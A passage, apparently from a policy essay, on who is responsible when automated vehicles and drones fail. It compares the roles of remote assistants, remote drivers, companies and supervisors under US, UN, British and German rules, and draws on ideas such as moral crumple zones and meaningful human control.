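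Waymo also told the senators that a worker's answer is one more input to the system. Koopman points out that the same is true of an accelerator pedal. In modern cars, a computer uses the pedal's position along with many other signals to set how much torque goes to the wheels, but people still consider the person pressing the pedal to be driving.

Waymo in effect replied for the companies in its letter to Markey, dated about two weeks after the hearing. It denied outright that it uses remote drivers. Koopman had complained that the company avoided giving such a denial at the hearing. According to the letter, the system makes every real-time decision, including how to avoid a collision, even while it waits for a remote worker's answer, and it can reject that answer.

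The system's ability to refuse advice is a weaker defence of this view than it looks, because a car with automatic emergency braking can overrule a driver who is accelerating towards a lorry, and that person is still the driver. A better reply to the pedal comparison is that driving involves continuous watching and correcting, and the remote assistant does neither. Someone with a foot on the pedal sees what the car does next and can lift the foot, whereas a Waymo assistant answers a question and then returns to the pool of assistants.

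This is also a problem for Koopman's own suggestion that a Waymo might count as a Level 2 vehicle for the few tens of seconds in which it seeks help. Vehicles can change levels during a trip, but a Level 2 driver has to correct the vehicle's mistakes immediately. A remote assistant who can't brake can't do that, so the label would give the assistant a driver's responsibilities without the means to meet them.

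Koopman's main point holds despite this difficulty. He thinks that arguments over the word "driver" let companies put off the question of accountability, and that what matters is whether the car and the remote worker are safe together. Markey (2026) takes a similar view in a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, writing that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be a valuable backup, but that poor oversight of them can create new risks.

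### A yes-or-no question

An invented case helps show where advice becomes control. A driverless taxi reaches roadworks after dark on a narrow road with one lane open. A workman holds a board with "stop" on one side and "go" on the other, but mud covers most of the lettering. The taxi stops. Its system can't read the board, so it sends a remote assistant, Amara, a picture and a question about whether the board shows "go". She has two buttons, yes and no. She thinks she can make out a G and presses yes.

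The taxi checks that the lane in front is clear, moves off and steers between the cones. The board read "stop", and a lorry is coming the other way round a bend. The system did all the steering and will do all the braking, and by the companies' definition Amara has only given information. But she made the decision to enter the lane. The taxi would have stayed where it was without her answer, and the system couldn't check that answer, since it had asked her because it couldn't read the board.

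Suppose instead that the obstacle is a parked van and the taxi requests permission to cross the centre line to get past. A cyclist is approaching, but Amara again says yes too readily. This time the taxi's sensors detect the cyclist, and it waits. Her answer can fairly be called advice, because it gave the system an option that the system could assess using its own sensors.

In both versions the taxi waits for an answer and acts on it. The difference is whether the system can detect a wrong answer before it causes harm. The companies' assurance that a vehicle will reject bad advice covers errors its sensors can detect, such as the examples in their letters of a cyclist about to cross the route or an object in the planned path. The assurance is much weaker when the question is what a sign or signal means. Markey's office doubts the assurance because a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop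 sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

A vehicle that is safe without a remote worker may not be safe with one, because the worker can introduce a hazard as well as remove one. A taxi that receives no answer from the worker stays put, which is usually safe, but a wrong answer may move it into danger that it would otherwise have avoided.

A defender of the companies might point out that a passenger who tells a driver "it's green" doesn't become the driver. But that driver has chosen to trust the passenger and can be asked to explain the choice afterwards. The taxi has no such person, and the nearest equivalents are the people who designed the system to trust Amara's answer.

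Calling Amara the driver would still overstate her role, because she couldn't look round the bend and had no brake. She did control one decision, which she based on a single picture, so a rule that recognises only drivers and advisers will not describe her role accurately.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, countries adopted UN Regulation No 185, which is not yet in force, and a companion global technical regulation. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), No 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It relies less on fixed tests with a pass mark than on requiring manufacturers to run a safety management system, set out a safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles once they are on the road.

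Both texts share the companies' premise that an active system does all of the driving, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The global regulation requires a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire dynamic driving task, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

That requirement gives Koopman's objection some practical force. If reading a signal is part of the driving task, a system that needs a person to read one is not performing the entire task at that moment. A manufacturer could answer that the system meets the requirement by stopping safely whenever it is unsure. The rules seem to allow this. According to guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they specify when a vehicle must reach a stopped state (the UN term is "mitigated risk condition") but not how or where, and stopping in lane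 is one possibility. A system could therefore satisfy the rules without any remote worker, even though the taxi service that uses it could hardly function without one.

The regulation contains little on the worker's role. UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a proposal to the drafting group, counted 19 mentions of remote functions in the draft and found that the draft defined only one of these functions, "remote termination", which means disabling an automated driving feature from a distance until someone lifts the block. The proposal asked that the next version define the other kinds of remote support and state which kinds the regulation covers. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the final changes before the vote, which were mostly corrections to numbering and brackets, with some amendments to fallback and data recording.

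GlobalAutoRegs reports that Britain took up the problem in October with a paper dividing remote support into four categories: remote termination, remote assistance, remote driving and fleet management, which is much the same as remote monitoring. Britain proposes agreeing on definitions before adding any requirements. A later requirement might cover how a system must perform when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive. The companies already promise that their vehicles cope with this, and such a rule would let authorities check.

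Under these definitions Amara would probably count as an assistant, because the taxi itself steered and braked. The British paper marks remote assistance for further consideration, and the group that will revise the rules has the subject on its work list. The group first meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and must deliver its drafts by January 2029.

### California and the federal government

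California's SB 1246 distinguishes remote drivers from assistance staff, who give the system directions or send it commands without taking direct control of the vehicle. According to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026), the law takes effect in July 2028 and requires remote drivers to be based in the United States and to hold a US driving licence.

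The licence and residence rules will therefore change little at first. Tesla's remote staff, who can drive the cars remotely, already work in the United States and hold US licences. Waymo's workers in the Philippines would fall outside those rules as long as the state accepts that they only assist. Amara would too, since pressing "yes" sends the taxi an answer without operating its controls. Waymo's 2 mph tool is harder to classify because its command also determines how the car moves.

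Other parts of the law may affect the companies more. They will need local technicians to deal with crashes and blocked streets, and they can be fined if a robotaxi obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles will decide how quickly they must respond. Lawmakers acted after driverless cars had stopped in the street and got in the way at police scenes. A stationary robotaxi can therefore be dangerous, and a remote worker who gets it moving again is doing safety work.

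California already regulates remote assistants to some extent. According to Nuro's letter, the department reviews remote assistants based in the state and adds them to the company's permits. Zoox, in its letter, cites a California regulation that its training must meet.

The federal government has no general rule on remote assistance. The United States belongs to the agreement behind the new global regulation, but membership doesn't make the regulation American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and may give written notice that it cannot.

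NHTSA has instead begun to update its guidance on automated driving, which companies can decline to follow. This is the first update since 2017, according to Holland & Knight (2026). On 31 July 2026 the agency opened a docket, a public file for comments, on the topics the new guidance should cover. One proposed chapter is "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight". GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter and take comments until 31 July 2027, or later if it extends the period.

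A proposed change to the federal brake standard would turn part of the companies' case into a legal requirement. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA wants onboard systems to control the brakes in vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. A maker could not rely on a system that sends braking commands only from outside the vehicle, so the vehicle would have to be able to stop itself whatever happened to the remote link.

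NHTSA can also attach conditions when it exempts a vehicle from the ordinary safety standards. Zoox's robotaxi has no conventional controls, and according to the company's letter, an earlier exemption for demonstration rides expressly permits remote guidance and imposes training and reporting requirements. In July 2026 the agency granted Zoox the first exemption for a commercial robotaxi. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) notes that the new exemption lets NHTSA authorise Zoox's operations in steps as the technology matures. Such conditions can directly govern the remote worker's job, but they bind only the company that asked for the exemption.

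## The view that the company should answer

A company decides how an automated vehicle behaves and what a driver or remote assistant can see and do when help is needed. Those choices are not made by the driver whose mind wanders without her noticing, or by the remote assistant who answers one question from one picture. Some lawyers, engineers and legislators therefore conclude that the organisation that builds or runs the vehicle should answer for how it drives, and that the driver and remote assistant should answer only for jobs they can do.

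Much of the case for holding the company responsible is that it controls the conditions people work under. A driver can't change how a Tesla checks where she is looking, and a robotaxi company decides how many remote assistants to hire, how to train them and which cameras they can look through. If the company decides badly, replacing an assistant with a more careful one won't help much.

The company also holds the evidence. It can study near misses across its whole fleet, not just one driver's, and correct the software in every car. Outsiders often can't see this data, such as RDW's figures on Tesla and the intervention rates that all seven companies withheld from Senator Markey. A company that has to pay for crashes has a reason to study its own data closely even when nobody else can.

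The company can also usually afford to pay. Lifelong care for one badly injured person can cost more than a remote worker will ever earn, and a fleet operator can spread that cost over all its fares.

### The moral crumple zone

The best-known argument for this view comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that a person who had little control over an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone" when it fails by taking the blame, which protects the technology and its makers at that person's expense.

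One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The valve appeared closed on the control panel, but the indicator showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Public accounts focused on their error, although it made sense given the readings in front of them.

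Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that automation had taken away their practice and then returned control to them in an emergency, though she does not claim that they flew well.

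Regulation 171 exposes a driver to a similar risk, because she stays in charge of a car that steers itself and cannot detect whether she is thinking about the road. But a driver who ignores three warnings because she is watching a film is not a crumple zone. She had control and gave it up, so it is fair to blame her. How far Elish's argument applies depends on how much the person could have done, which varies between systems.

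### The responsibility gap

Elish is concerned with blame that falls on the wrong person. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias had earlier raised the worry that nobody may deserve the blame.

Matthias starts from the widely accepted principle that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew enough about what was happening and had control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets both conditions, because the machine does what it was designed to do. A machine that learns follows rules that no person wrote, and neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do in every case. Under this principle, neither is responsible for what they could not foresee. Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility won't cover them.

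Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, made this argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could not foresee every choice it would make. The commander sent it into battle but did not pick the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths, so he concludes that using such a weapon is wrong.

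People who want companies to answer sometimes cite the gap as a reason to spare the driver, but if unpredictability excuses her, it seems to excuse the manufacturer too. The best reply is that a company can know its system will sometimes surprise everyone and release it anyway. Similarly, English law generally makes the keeper of a tiger pay for a mauling, even if the keeper wasn't careless and nobody could have predicted when it would happen. Today's cars also fit Matthias's description only loosely, since makers mostly train the software before they release it and can test each version first.

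The tiger analogy settles who should pay, but it is less help in deciding who deserves blame. A manufacturer that tested thoroughly and still did not foresee a failure may owe compensation without having done anything wrong, and then there may be no one to blame.

### Rules that ask for a human and stop there

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, explains why regulators keep giving people jobs they cannot do. The professors call the problem the MABA-MABA trap, after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker worried about a machine's weaknesses adds a person who lacks them, and expects to get the strengths of both. But the combination has its own faults. The person may trust the machine too much, or get control back too late to use it.

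A law might require a human to correct errors, take over in an emergency, slow a process down, or simply be accountable. These purposes call for different working conditions. A person needs time, information and a working override to catch errors, but can be made accountable just by being named on a form. If a law doesn't specify the purpose, it can easily create a role that provides only accountability, while its drafters believe the person will be able to catch errors.

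Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He found that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The requirement then makes matters worse, because it lets an agency justify adopting a doubtful system by pointing to a safeguard that doesn't work. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

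Green was writing about decisions such as bail and welfare, but he criticises the kind of assumption the UN drafters make when they state that a driver's involvement "is deemed to compensate" for a system's gaps. Regulation 171 is better than many of the 41 policies he reviewed because it at least requires carmakers to monitor the driver, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that a supervising driver catches enough of the system's mistakes.

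Neither work argues for taking people out of the loop altogether. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want regulators to govern the person and machine as a single system, as they already do in parts of the railway and nuclear industries. This would require rules on interfaces, training and staffing, which only a company can carry out.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has written much of this view into its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, though most of the scheme is not yet in operation. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the vehicle must do this "without being controlled or monitored by a human". Every system approved under Regulation 171 would fail this test, because each needs somebody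 to watch the road.

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The entity must appoint a named manager responsible for giving regulators the information they need. A public register will show which entity is responsible for each vehicle. If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, regulators can sanction the entity.

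According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances each feature may drive, how to switch it on and off, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge". A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not controlling it while the feature is on. This person is usually the fallback user of an SAE Level 3 car.

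The user-in-charge has an immunity that drivers under Regulation 171 do not have. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence under the Act. The immunity covers how the vehicle drives, including its signals and lights, but not the person's condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge can still face prosecution. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) explains that the user-in-charge also remains responsible for roadworthiness and for taking over when the car issues a transition demand, a timed request to resume control.

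The immunity can still protect a person just after the car returns control to her. If the car drifts towards the wrong lane before the handover, and she commits an offence a second later because of where it has put her, she can still be immune unless her own driving after the handover falls below what could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver.

Some journeys, such as those in a robotaxi, will have no user-in-charge. The Act provides for a licensed operator to oversee these journeys and deal with problems such as a breakdown or a passenger in distress. The self-driving entity answers for the driving and the operator for the oversight, though the same company may be both.

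A remote assistant like Amara, who told a taxi that a muddy board read "go", would presumably work for the operator. If the taxi then hit a lorry head-on, the entity would be the obvious party to answer for the crash, because the taxi was driving itself. The entity might argue that the operator's employee made the fatal decision. The operator could respond that a vehicle that needs a person to read a stop board should never have passed the self-driving test. Both companies would have lawyers and records, so their dispute would be fairer than one between a company and Amara.

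### What Britain has still to do

The government has to finish the rules before it can authorise anything under the full scheme. It opened a consultation on the safety standard on 17 June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, and closed it on 9 September. The draft sets the standard for self-driving vehicles at that of a careful and competent human driver. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports this standard on behalf of the technology industry, and notes that it is materially higher than the average driver's. Parliament still has to approve the final statement of safety principles.

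techUK expects a further consultation, on the wider regulatory framework, around the turn of the year. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) anticipates broader use of approved vehicles from 2027. It also lists a practical obstacle for insurers, who need access to the vehicle's data to establish whether the person or the system was driving. Because a statute can move responsibility from one to the other at the press of a button, someone must be able to prove when the button was pressed.

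The rules on advertising are further along. On 7 July 2026 the Department for Transport laid regulations before Parliament that reserve terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "drive itself" for vehicles the government has authorised or listed. Other wording, such as "robotaxi", will come under a broader offence of confusing people about what a vehicle can do. A conviction can bring up to two years in prison. This makes companies answerable even for ordinary driver assistance, where the driver is otherwise responsible, if they advertise it in a way that tempts the driver to stop watching the road.

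### Treating the computer as a driver

The British scheme mostly concerns offences and regulatory penalties. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman address American civil liability in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023). They propose that legislatures recognise a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. A computer can't appear in court or pay damages, so the manufacturer would answer for its negligence.

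The proposal aims to make ordinary crash cases as simple as they are with human drivers. An injured person in the United States can already sue a manufacturer over a defective product, but proving a defect in driving software may require expensive experts and access to the code. Under the proposal, a court would hold the computer to the same standard as a human driver. If a careful person would have stopped at a red light and the computer went through it, the computer would be negligent, regardless of why the software failed to stop.

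Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, a company also couldn't excuse an occasional bad crash by arguing that its cars crash less often than people do. Courts already apply this rule to human drivers. Someone who runs over a pedestrian on a crossing can't use thirty years without an accident as a defence. The British draft has a similar emphasis, since it describes how a vehicle should behave and sets no numerical target.

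A rule that judges each failure by human standards could slow the spread of a system that saves lives, because a computer may fail in ways no human would and still be far safer overall. Widen and Koopman can answer that the duty makes the company pay for the careless driving that remains but doesn't forbid anyone to sell the car. If the car crashes much less often than human drivers do, the company should owe less than those drivers now owe.

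Cars that share the driving with a person are harder to fit into the scheme, and the two authors treat them separately in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023). Among other things, they would give the human at least ten seconds after a takeover request before she could share liability for a crash. A company could still design a faster handover, but it would carry the risk.

### Drones without pilots

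In aviation, the clearest attempt to move responsibility from a person to a company is Part 108, which the Federal Aviation Administration proposed in August 2025. The rules would apply to drones that fly beyond the sight of anyone on the ground. They would cover work such as parcel delivery, crop spraying and surveying, generally below 400 feet, with aircraft that weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) and carry no passengers.

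Under the existing rules for small commercial drones, a certificated remote pilot is in command, and flying out of sight requires a waiver. Part 108 has no pilot role, and the company, as operator, must meet the requirement for safe operation, which the FAA calls a "corporate responsibility model". DroneXL (2025) quotes the agency's reasoning that the pilot's role has shrunk as drones have become more autonomous, so certifying a pilot no longer fits the operation.

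The proposal replaces the pilot with an operations supervisor, who is in charge of the whole programme, and a flight coordinator, who oversees flights as they happen and steps in if necessary. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, neither needs an FAA pilot certificate. The coordinator must have five hours' experience on the particular model within the past year, and the proposal limits duty to 14 hours a day and 50 a week.

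The coordinator could not fly the drone by hand, because the proposal rules out sticks, pedals and throttles, and allows buttons or touchscreens only for simple commands such as a new height or heading. If the manufacturer's approved instructions don't call for a coordinator, the drone may fly with nobody watching it. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators also objected to the loss of manual control.

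Despite its label, the proposal does not make responsibility purely corporate. DroneXL quotes the preamble's description of the supervisor as "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones. American law describes the captain of a single aircraft in almost the same words. But a captain can land the aircraft herself, whereas a supervisor with dozens of drones in the air depends on software, coordinators and a budget that her employer sets. If the final rule keeps this wording without giving her the power to ground the fleet, it could create a new moral crumple zone at the supervisory level.

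The FAA has proposed scaling its oversight to the risk. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a delivery company could fly up to 100 active drones with a simple permit. A larger fleet, heavier aircraft or flights over more densely populated areas would need a certificate, which would require the company to run a safety management system and an FAA-accepted training programme.

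The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) notes that its contents were not public. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the rule is still under review, and Congress has set a deadline of 7 December. The agency reopened comments in January on how drones and crewed aircraft should avoid each other, so that part of the rule is the most likely to change. It is not known whether the final rule keeps the corporate model.

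### The pilots' objection

Pilots' organisations want the scheme to include a certificated person again. The Transportation Trades Department's *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025), a letter from a federation of 39 unions, endorses the comments of the airline pilots' union and asks the FAA to hold remote pilots to the same training and certification standards as commercial pilots. It considers five hours too low, since airline and charter rules require at least 25 hours of revenue flying with a check pilot. It also argues that many of a pilot's tasks remain when the pilot leaves the aircraft, some of them with the person on the ground.

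AOPA (2025), which represents private pilots, asked for less in a joint statement with other aviation groups. The groups would accept either a licence or a defined training standard for supervisors and coordinators. The Pilot Institute, a training company that signed the statement, also made its own comments, which DroneXL (2025) summarises. It compared these roles to that of airline dispatchers, who need a certificate and 200 hours of training even though they don't touch the controls either.

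The FAA answers that a certificate tests skills the new job doesn't use. That is a fair reply to the unions, because there is little sense in testing hand flying if people will have no control stick, but it doesn't address the comparison with dispatchers. A coordinator who decides whether to recall a drone in worsening weather needs judgement and knowledge, and under the proposal it is mostly her employer who decides whether she has enough of either.

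A certificate also gives its holder some independence. It belongs to her, not the company, so she can take it to another job. She can also lose it if she goes along with something reckless, and both facts make it easier for her to refuse an order. Certifying individuals is compatible with corporate responsibility, as in aviation, where both the airline and its pilots need certificates.

According to AOPA, two Amazon delivery drones, each weighing more than 50 pounds, hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other in autumn 2025. AOPA declined to guess at the cause but thought the repetition pointed to a systemic problem, which is the sort of failure a company should answer for. The other side could also use the accident, because an alert person with the authority to stop flights might have saved the second drone.

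### If the company answers, does anybody?

A more general objection is that blame is hard to assign within a company. One team trains the software, another approves the release, a contractor staffs the remote centre, and each can truthfully claim to have made only a small part of the decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. If the company is fined, shareholders may bear the loss while everyone who made the decisions keeps their job. Holding a driver responsible is crude by comparison, but it does identify a particular person.

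Britain's named manager is one response. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also makes it an offence for a self-driving entity or licensed operator to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they need. The offence is aggravated if someone dies or is seriously injured. This covers the conduct most deserving of punishment, hiding a known danger. It might not cover someone like the operations manager in the earlier example, who cut the side cameras to save money and ignored two warnings, unless he also misled the regulator. Ordinary criminal law might cover him, depending on what prosecutors could prove he knew.

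Holding the company responsible depends on regulators who have the access and time to examine its operations. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* supports shifting responsibility from pilots to operators as a better match for how commercial drone fleets work. But it warns that routine flights without enough inspectors, maintenance standards or enforcement powers could undermine public confidence.

Others fear that people will take less care once somebody else is responsible. The worry is weaker for a user-in-charge, because she is in the car and loses her immunity if she ignores a transition demand. It is stronger for remote staff, who are in no physical danger, but their employers can train, supervise and dismiss them, which gives them plenty of reason to pay attention. The same reasoning also applies to companies. If the driver always takes the blame, the maker has less reason to spend money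 on better warnings, and its carelessness affects every car it sells.

That last power can be misused. Under the British Act and the American proposal, as described so far, a company could pay the victim, accept the fine and then sack the assistant who pressed the button, so she would still take the blame even though she was not taken to court.

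## The view that a remote person can answer if the job is built for it

People who hold the fourth view think a remote person can answer for an automated vehicle, but only if her job gives her the information, time, authority and skill to affect what it does. They reason from examples such as air traffic control. A controller works at a distance from the aircraft she directs, but she would still be blamed for carelessly clearing two of them onto the same runway. She has radar, a radio, a licence and the authority to make a pilot wait.

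A regulator who accepts this view has to examine the job as closely as the vehicle, including what appears on the screen, how late it arrives and whether the worker may refuse a request. The company is then responsible for the design of the job, including any decision to disconnect the cameras, and the remote driver is responsible for what she does within it, such as turning up drunk.

### Meaningful human control

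The philosophical case for this view comes from a debate about weapons. By 2015 many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but they had not settled what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed an account that also covers cars. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little.

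The two philosophers build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of individual responsibility. Under that account, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. The process doesn't respond to reasons if, for example, a severe phobia stops her from leaving the house even to save a neighbour. It isn't her own if she has been brainwashed into acting on somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the account to processes that run through machines and several people, and argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

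Tracking means that the system, including its human operators, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what would have happened if the facts had been different. One of the paper's examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because it had learned to detect snow and most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have classed a husky in snow as a wolf. A system can therefore have an excellent record without tracking what matters. For cars, the relevant reasons are mainly those behind traffic law and the safety of other people, and a driver's wish to get home sooner counts for much less.

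Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink.

One person must have both kinds of understanding. In the paper's example of failure, programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Together they know enough to prevent the mistake, but neither is in a position to do so.

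Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that control doesn't require closeness in space or time, which supports the view that a remote person can answer for what a vehicle does. But their tracing condition requires only that somebody meet it, and that may be a designer who has never seen the control room. Naming a remote worker in a rule doesn't mean she meets it. If the law will blame her for part of what a vehicle does, she should meet the condition herself for that part.

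### How three jobs compare

A driver who supervises an assistance system under Regulation 171 can correct any mistake she notices in time. While she pays attention, she and the car together track the relevant reasons fairly well. When her mind wanders, the car relies on its sensors alone, and if they miss a stationary lorry, it won't respond to the lorry. Tracing is doubtful too. She probably knows she will be blamed, but she may not know what the car fails to detect, because nobody can guarantee that she has read the instructions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would want evidence that drivers are able and motivated to do what the rules expect, and new training or licensing if they aren't.

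For a remote driver, tracking depends on the equipment and on what the car does by itself when the link fails. If a pedestrian steps into the road, she can brake for him only if a camera shows him, the picture arrives in time and her command reaches the car. An employer can train a remote driver and test what she has understood, so tracing is easier to secure than with private motorists. But she may not feel responsible. The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023), advice to the government from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, warns that remote drivers may have to fight a subconscious impression that they are playing a video game.

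Amara's job as a remote assistant fails both tests. She pressed "yes" in reply to a taxi's query about whether a muddy board read "go". The board read "stop", but the taxi entered the lane, as it would have if the board had read "go", so its behaviour did not track the board. She had buttons for "yes" and "no" but none for "can't tell". A "can't tell" button would have been easy to add and might have kept the taxi where it was.

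The tracing problem resembles the one with the weapon. The taxi's designers knew that it couldn't check Amara's answer, but they could regard the answer as her responsibility. Amara may have believed that the taxi would reject a bad answer, as robotaxi companies say their vehicles do, even though she knew that her answer mattered. Telling her which answers the taxi can check would be an easy improvement.

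### Germany's technical supervisor

German law has a role much like Amara's, but with more protection. Since 2021 the Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas if a technical supervisor stands by. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, sets out how the vehicle and the supervisor must work together. The supervisor is a person, not a company, and can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. She doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly, because it must be able to drive without that.

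If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must first put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends her the data she needs to assess them. The vehicle is standing still while she decides, so she has time that a supervising driver on a motorway never has. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre she specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. If the link breaks or an intruder gains access to it, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

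The Act also limits the supervisor's duty to assess and release manoeuvres to cases where the data let her judge the situation and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger traffic. Her other duties are to deactivate the vehicle when it signals the need, to act on its reports about its own condition, and to contact the passengers when it has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

In Germany, Amara would have had a legal basis for answering "can't tell". Because mud covered the lettering, she would have had no duty to let the taxi go, and doing so might have been negligent. She could have cited the rule to her employer to justify refusing, but the rule would also have made it fairer to blame her if she guessed.

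The supervisor's qualifications under a 2022 ordinance include a driving licence, training and a technical education, such as an engineering degree or a technician's diploma. These requirements go far beyond what the American robotaxi companies described in their letters to Senator Markey. An engineering degree doesn't help a supervisor read a dirty sign, but it may help her understand why the vehicle has sent a request, which is the part of tracing that Amara lacked.

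The supervisor is liable only if she breaches her duties through negligence or intent. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, ordinary tort law applies to her. The Act presumes that a driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but not that the supervisor was. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable to anyone injured even if no one was careless.

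### Germany's remote drivers

Until 1 December 2025, a remote worker in Germany could approve a manoeuvre but could not normally drive the vehicle through it. On that date a separate ordinance opened public roads to remote driving for five years. heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* reports that a Berlin car-sharing service will be able to deliver rental cars remotely to customers' doors.

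Under Germany's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), the remote person is legally the driver for as long as she controls the vehicle or is supposed to. She therefore has a driver's duties and is subject to the presumption of fault. In return, the ordinance specifies her working conditions in unusual detail.

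| What the driver needs | What the ordinance requires |
|---|---|
| Information | For cars and vans, a forward view at least 210 degrees wide; sound from around the vehicle, which nobody can switch off; a display of the vehicle's path, its stopping distance and the current latency |
| Time | A total delay of at most 0.2 seconds, or a lower speed; never more than 80 km/h; only one vehicle at a time |
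| Authority | Hand and foot controls, an emergency stop, and no start until she confirms that she is ready |
| Skill | A minimum age of 21, three years with the right licence, the health standards for drivers who carry passengers, and training in subjects such as latency and motion sickness from screens |

The 0.2 seconds include the time the picture takes to get from the camera to the screen and the time the command takes to get back to the brakes or steering. At 80 km/h the vehicle travels 4.44 metres in that time. If the delay grows, the driver must slow down so that the vehicle travels no farther during the delay than it did in 0.2 seconds at the original speed. The new speed is the old speed multiplied by 0.2 and divided by the actual delay in seconds, so a delay of 0.25 seconds reduces 80 km/h to 64 km/h.

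If the delay is still 0.25 seconds when the vehicle reaches 64 km/h, the system repeats the calculation and gets 51 km/h, then 41. If the link stays slow, the vehicle eventually slows to a crawl. This is a sensible way to treat latency, because the driver can't repair the link but can choose a lower speed. It doesn't settle whether 0.2 seconds is short enough or how often real networks achieve it.

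If an essential connection breaks, the vehicle must detect this and stop safely without the driver. Its emergency braking system must be separate from the system that performs this stop. The control station must check continuously that the driver is present and attentive, and she must pass a breath test for alcohol before each shift. The vehicle stops if she leaves her seat, but if her attention lapses, she gets a warning first.

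Both the driver and the station must be in Germany, where the authorities can reach them. The driver must also be employed by the vehicle's keeper, so the keeper can't outsource the driving and then claim not to know how the contractor trains people.

### The British advice on failed connections

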